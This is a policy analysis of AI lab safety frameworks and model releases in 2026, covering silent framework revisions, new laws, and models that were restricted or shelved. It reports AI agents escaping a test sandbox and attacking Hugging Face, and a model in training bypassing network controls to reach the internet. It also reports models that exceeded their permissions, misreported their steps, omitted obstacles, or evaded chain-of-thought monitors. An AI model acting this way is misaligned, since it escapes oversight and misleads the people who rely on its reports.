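On 26 February, two days after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its technology, a decision that attracted far more attention than the new version. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current AI was not reliable enough. It lost its contract the next day, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours.

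On Saturday 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store, though Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described it as the most downloaded app in the country. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* ranked Claude fourth on Android in the United States, where ChatGPT still led. Claude first overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads on Monday 2 March, according to data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026).

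Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. On the Saturday, about four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, and ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13%. But it had only 2% fewer US users than a week earlier, and its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

Claude was also climbing before the dispute. Lee ranks it 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January. 9to5Mac reported that it first entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER that Claude had been in the top ten almost every day since 8 February, while Lee's figures imply that it was outside the top 20 on 22 February. The accounts don't quite agree, but the dispute evidently sped up a rise that advertising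 and new products had already started.

In a single week, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise and gained a record number of users. The figures are consistent with users not caring about the promise, or not having heard of it. But they are a poor test of whether the public rewards visible stands more than release standards, because the Pentagon news would have masked any small loss of users over version 3.0.

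It is also unclear whether users were rewarding safety. Anthropic's two red lines restrict how a customer may use a model and don't set a test that the model must pass before release. According to Axios, OpenAI's contract had similar red lines, so people who switched may have gained little protection. Some were reacting to politics. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and people leaving ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump.

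The episode shows that customers can act quickly when a dispute is easy to understand and a rival's app is free to download. They have much less reason to react to a change in a pause commitment, which concerns a model that doesn't exist yet and a danger that mostly threatens other people. Customers in this episode also wanted different things from Anthropic. One very large customer dropped it for being too restrictive and immediately found another supplier, while many small ones joined because of the same restriction.

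### Changes the labs did not point out

Anthropic at least said openly that it was giving up its pause commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) examined how often labs weaken their frameworks without saying so. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version they could find of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 files in all, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions.

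Zhu then compared consecutive versions of the same framework, commitment by commitment, across twelve pairs and 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know about it.

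The answer could be yes, partly or no. "Partly" means that the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without saying how it had changed. Under the strict standard, a change is silent if the answer is "partly" or "no"; under the lenient standard, it is silent only if the answer is "no". Of the 392 material changes in the eight revisions that companies had explained, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one.

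| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
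| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation published | No explanation published |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, the share falls to about 48%. Neither percentage shows whether the additions make up for the losses, because a promise to pause counts the same as a promise to publish a summary.

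Companies were also less likely to disclose weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight explained revisions. When OpenAI added its competitor clause in 2025, for example, it also made its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" discretionary. It left this out of its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate. It dropped the number in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its thresholds.

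Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0, by far the largest change. By the strict standard, Anthropic's long explanation of that revision didn't mention 58 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu does not infer that companies hid these changes deliberately. The people who write a list of changes may describe only the ones they care about. The study also does not show that competition caused the weakening. A lab might drop a commitment because it turned out to be useless, as Anthropic says of some of its own. The figures give only limited support to the fear that other labs would copy Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta each strengthened more commitments than they weakened when they revised their frameworks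 in 2026, although the index panel faults both for retreating on pausing.

The study's largest weakness is that AI models did most of the coding. A version of Claude made the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models checked a sample. Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded anything independently. On the sample, the checking models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on which changes a company had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates were three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's, so the 64% could easily be somewhat too high. Claude was also coding its own maker's policies, though the results don't obviously favor Anthropic.

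The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and falls to 49% if each section of a document counts once. Eight revisions are too few to rank the companies. It is also hard to say whether 64% is unusual, because nobody has measured how often other industries revise their standards silently.

Even at the lower figures, a critic who relies on what labs say about their revisions will miss much of the weakening. In the eight explained revisions, companies weakened 187 commitments and strengthened 54, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Among the changes they fully announced, the ratio was only about 2.2 to 1. Someone who reads only the current text will also miss weakening, because removed commitments no longer appear there. This is a problem for scorecards, which mostly grade the latest version, and for auditors who check a lab against its own policy, because the lab can pass either test by lowering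 its standard first.

Silent changes are at least an easy problem to fix. The redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while its written summaries, by the strict standard, failed to disclose two of them. Outsiders can also find silent changes by comparing the versions themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, and Zhu's method shows that AI can do much of the tedious work.

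### What the law now requires

Four jurisdictions have made parts of these voluntary practices mandatory, or soon will. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

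In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and reassess it at least once a year. When they update it, they must include a list of changes with how and why each was made, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

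These rules would not have exposed most of the silent changes. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed, and Zhu found no drop in the rate of silent changes after California's law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, too few revisions to establish a trend. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. Readers would also need the old texts to check such a list. Anthropic's separate document on legal compliance lists the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three.

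The laws also make it harder to tell what pressure from competitors and critics achieves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These improvements may only mean that the labs were preparing to comply, whereas a year or two earlier they might have been a sign that labs were competing on safety or responding to critics.

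Legal risk may also explain some of the weakening. California requires a lab to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking an ambitious promise can now bring a penalty as well as embarrassment. A cautious lawyer would advise promising less, or keeping the ambitious goals in a document that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for their legal obligations. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect. But the company didn't cite the law as a reason, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since well before then, so the law was at most a contributing cause.

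Voluntary pressure should be easiest to see in things that no law requires. Williams and Freund hope that other labs will copy Risk Reports, but this would be weaker evidence of such pressure because, as they also observe, the contents largely overlap with what California and the EU already expect. Better evidence would be a rival that starts publishing redlines or graded safety goals, or promises to match competitors' safeguards as Anthropic has. Outside review is useful evidence for now, but a lab that invites reviewers in during 2027 may be responding to its critics or preparing for the audits due in Illinois from 2028.

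## Restricted, withheld and delayed models, April to December 2026

In 2026, the leading labs weakened their written promises to pause, but two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also began holding models back. Between April and December, they restricted or delayed several of their most capable systems, and OpenAI shelved one. The order of events only partly supports attributing this caution to public alarm about AI, which grew over the same months.

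| Date | Decision | What outsiders had recently learned or done | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected users | No known fault in the model | Its hacking ability |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models until 1 July | The US government forced the withdrawal | Export controls |
| 7 and 18 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and slows its training | The Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July | Astra's hacking ability and the break-in |
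| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber functions for a few partners only | METR had reported on the Hugging Face agents | Risk of cyberattacks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its top models | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI apologized the same day for an intrusion into Australian government websites | Poor results in alignment tests |
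| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | California sued OpenAI on 16 November | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 30 November | Anthropic moves its next training run from November to January | Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

### From Mythos to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any outsider had reported a fault in it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself disclosed the model's leap in cyber capabilities and published detailed test results before releasing it.

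In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as a licensing system in practice. This is the clearest case in 2026 of outsiders changing a release, but the government had a power to forbid releases that journalists and customers lack.

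In July, Hugging Face reported that AI agents had broken into part of its systems, and later traced them to OpenAI. The agents had left their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills, with some of their usual refusals reduced. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, it disclosed that it had withdrawn a different unreleased model. Transformer reports that this model had posted its test results online despite an instruction to keep them private.

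On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, was "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down.

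OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and confirmed the Critical rating. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners got its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic had restricted a model with strong hacking skills five months earlier, so OpenAI may have followed its example, though both labs also faced the same danger and the same government.

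In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true, because a model can violate restrictions less often overall while becoming more likely to commit one dangerous type of violation.

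### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The first was staying within scope and authorization. In testing, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. The second was honesty about its work. The model was less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at telling users which steps it had and hadn't taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

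It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping short or taking an easy way out when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when it "hits friction". For example, a user might ask an agent to update a budget when the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent would give up or guess the missing numbers, while an overreaching one would find another way into the file. The user probably wants the agent to ask, but training that rewards finished tasks can easily teach it to bypass the restriction.

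Customers pay for finished work, so they would have noticed the improvement first. They might not have noticed for months that the agent was exceeding its permissions, particularly because it had also become worse at reporting what it did. OpenAI therefore gave up a model that was in one respect more attractive to buyers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

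GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and only weeks old, though, so under the rule for delaying a release, the lab had fairly little to lose by waiting. It had an unusual amount to lose from exposure in a month when the news was full of AI agents accessing systems they shouldn't.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its published results give some idea of the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet.

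The new model appears to have met the standard on scope. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's external tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had a greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to the second fault for which the company had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore doesn't require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one on every test. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. OpenAI may also have been satisfied because extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, or it may accept some dishonesty from a model that stays within its permissions. Jain publicly gave neither scores for GPT-6.1 nor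 a passing mark, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The system card also contains several results that make the passing grades less reassuring. The model was more aware of being tested, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score may be less safe. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

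It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting this but did not think its extra monitoring would be enough when it was most needed.

### The requirements OpenAI added

OpenAI says it has raised its requirements for training, testing and deploying models since July. OpenAI published most of the rules on monitoring and isolation in August. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing as the company's chief global affairs officer, added a compulsory set of alignment tests before wider internal use of Astra. Altman announced in September that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more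 capable. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards.)

| Requirement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier models train without live internet access | Not directly, though an escape shows that the barrier failed |
| Monitors watch every training run and test in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | Not directly |
| Staff pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert | Only through OpenAI's own incident reports |
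| A safety case precedes each major reinforcement learning run | Only if OpenAI shares the document |
| Astra must pass alignment tests before wider internal use | Only if OpenAI shares the results |
| Only approved partners can use Astra's strongest cyber functions | Partly, because customers can see what the model refuses |

The most important entries concern what happens inside the company. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the leading labs still do much of their testing internally. The evaluators who entered OpenAI in November may be able to check some of these rules, on the terms the company set.

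An incident on 20 September tested one of the new rules. A model in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The safety case for that run had assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitors would notice if it did. The monitors did raise an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This caused confusion, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If this counted as a top-priority alert, as seems likely, the staff missed their own deadline by about two hours.

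Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published it. The incident report is better evidence of the company's internal standard than the August announcement, because it records how people behaved when something went wrong. The response it describes was fairly strict. OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved, even though its reward system had correctly penalized the behavior.

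*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt requirements that a lab sets for itself. It compares AI labs with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. At both, people followed the approved procedures and still drifted into disaster. Each safe flight made a known fault look more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to halt flights had to prove that the next one was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues think AI labs are open to the same drift, since each uneventful release lowers the burden of proof for the next.

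The comparison uses cases chosen because each ended badly and investigators had documented it thoroughly, so it shows how drift works but not how common it is. The record from September is mixed. OpenAI did not ship GPT-6.1 Astra, though a lab in advanced drift would have found a reason to. Yet within three months it had released at least three models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) at its highest danger rating for cybersecurity, a level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

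### What prompted the decisions

The first test of whether scrutiny caused a change is whether the change followed exposure. The September training pause came before exposure, since OpenAI stopped the faulty run on 20 September and told the public about it on 25 September. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which means OpenAI counts it from the day of the incident. OpenAI also decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company had seen its test results.

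By then, however, the risks of AI were getting a great deal of attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace. OpenAI was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop it from developing new products until a third party had approved its safety standards. Releasing an agent known to exceed its permissions would have been very hard to defend that week.

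California sued seven weeks after the shelving, so its lawsuit can't explain that decision or the training pause. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, so legal pressure in general is a more plausible influence than the California case.

The second test, comparing labs, is less useful than it should be because Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents, which left no obvious unexposed lab for comparison. The rivals did influence each other's promises. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to admit outside auditors after Anthropic had committed to it in writing. Cases in which one lab's caution made another hold back a model are harder to find.

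OpenAI's two pauses might have influenced Anthropic's delay, which followed them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and building restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. The training run had been due in November, so the company had very likely decided to postpone it before Axios reported its employees' fears on 24 November.

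The stock market listing could have discouraged the delay, because public shareholders may dislike a company that slows down, or made it easier, because Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing, which could look as if it had waited until it had the money. But Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, while the company was still private. Fortune reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, so the delay had not visibly frightened investors.

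The third test is whether a lab had a sufficient reason for its decision other than attention from the public or rivals. Taken individually, nearly every decision here had one. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra had alarming cyber results, GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in its tests, and the September pause followed a breach of the network controls.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed dates from May 2025, when OpenAI promised, after complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, that bad behavior alone could block a launch. Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved Astra for bad behavior alone. Scrutiny probably contributed most to the shelving through that earlier promise, which is easy to miss when looking only at the events of September 2026.

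### Do the warnings serve the labs?

Some critics think the labs' calls for caution are partly a sales pitch. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* called the timing of OpenAI's warnings "a little suspect". Cheaper models from China, Google and Meta were becoming good enough for many customers, and talk of an alien intelligence suggests that they can't match the expensive ones. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* describes a related conflict, in which labs warn of a danger and then supply the safeguards and tests and define acceptable risk. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, said in the article that developers are often best placed to understand their models but face an inherent tension when they certify their own products.

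Others think the warnings are wrong. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them "doomsday narratives", though he also has a financial interest because Nvidia sells chips to the labs. President Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when demand for GPT-6 Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The shortage might have made a pause in training easier to accept, if OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped testing models, or why it published an embarrassing account of the cause of the pause.

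Warnings are a poor guide to a lab's motives because they cost little and can attract customers, talent and friendly regulation. Holding back a finished product costs money, as does monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored system. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings, so they evidently did not consider them good marketing. Another investor told Axios the warnings were credible.

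The suspicion is more persuasive when it concerns regulation. Established companies often welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Lehane asks for rules that cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt startups, which would avoid the most obvious form of this problem. Expensive requirements could still deter a company that hoped to join that handful. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported slower development provided that a few organizations didn't control the mechanism, which suggests he saw the problem too.

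### Withheld from customers, available to staff

Release standards don't cover what a lab does with a model it has not released. OpenAI said that, according to tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the company had adequate rules for its customers but not for its own use of models.

Scrutiny focused on releases could make this worse. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic described Mythos as "widely used internally" late in its development, and said its staff became about four times as productive on average with the preview version. A lab that holds back such a model loses sales but keeps much of its value for research, and gives critics less to criticize.

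Suppose that six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident after release from 3% to 1%. If employees use the model during those months, and each month of internal use carries a 0.5% chance of a serious accident, the delay removes two percentage points of risk but adds about three. The delay would reduce overall risk only if the lab also restricted internal use.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Labs used new models internally long before anyone criticized their releases, and OpenAI's September pause covered internal testing and tool use as well as training. In the week of the pause pledges, Altman argued that the older safety frameworks had focused on finished models and that attention must now shift to how labs develop them, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He changed his mind after an internal test had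 harmed another company. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about the test.

Labs may soon face a harder choice about whether to release their strongest models. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might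 slow down or hold back.

An unreleased model could do harm without breaking into anything. Transformer reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A misaligned model could change some numbers in an experiment or steer researchers away from a useful idea, which might affect the models that come after it.

The law gives outsiders only a partial view of how labs use their models internally. California requires labs to cover internal use in their quarterly risk reports, and the European code asks them to describe how they have used a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what labs must disclose about internal use or what they must make public. They propose that each lab report what its internal models can do, what staff use them for, how it guards against misbehavior, and who may use the models. To describe staff use, for example,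 a lab would disclose how long its models usually work without human direction and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

Such disclosure can lead to repairs. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Disclosure can also backfire, as the theory of disclosure predicts. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. A lab that admitted its models work for days with little oversight would attract criticism that it could have avoided by saying nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing brief summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They accept that this can't remove a lab's fear that the regulators and evaluators will dislike what they see.

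### Employees as witnesses

Outsiders see little of internal deployment, so they rely heavily on employees who are willing to describe it. Several employees objected in public in 2026, including Coxon and David Robinson. Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

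On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

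Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. A lab needs to protect some information, including details that would help somebody steal a model. But the effect on other employees is the same whatever the company's motive. The three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee with a worrying test result now has a reason to hesitate before discussing it with an evaluator.

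The Axios report appeared six weeks later, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. Fear may still have changed the kind of information employees disclose. Telling a reporter about a general worry is safer for an employee than giving METR a specific result, but much less useful for judging a model. Barkett and colleagues suggest that labs should have to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the launch's chain of command. This would help only if employees believed they could object without losing their jobs.

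### The cost of pausing alone

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it complained that it can't see its rivals' standards. The company wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared standards so that careful labs don't fall behind careless ones. Lehane had already promised to work on voluntary standards with other labs, and asked Congress for mandatory ones. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had not supported before.

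An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half. Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American labs. Yet OpenAI's visible losses were modest. Its next Astra model came out in November instead of October, with prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. By the company's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. A lab can apparently pause for days or weeks and stay competitive, but OpenAI's request for common rules suggests that it does not expect to stay competitive through a pause of months.

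Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had made the same point in August, telling Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. The labs disagreed about whether they could arrange a joint pause. Amodei argued that they needed an antitrust exemption before they could coordinate, and OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would be illegal. Altman replied that each lab could begin by itself and that governments were needed mainly for international coordination.

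OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds for shared standards partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a lab would have to show that it can still monitor its models. This requirement would constrain OpenAI early, because its models are among the most capable and are getting better at evading monitors in its own tests. The proposal therefore doesn't look designed to burden only OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI has also published its perplexity figures over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

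The figures are comparable only if every lab tests its models on the same text and none has trained on it. Someone would have to verify both conditions for models the public has never seen, and the labs currently decide who gets access to those models.
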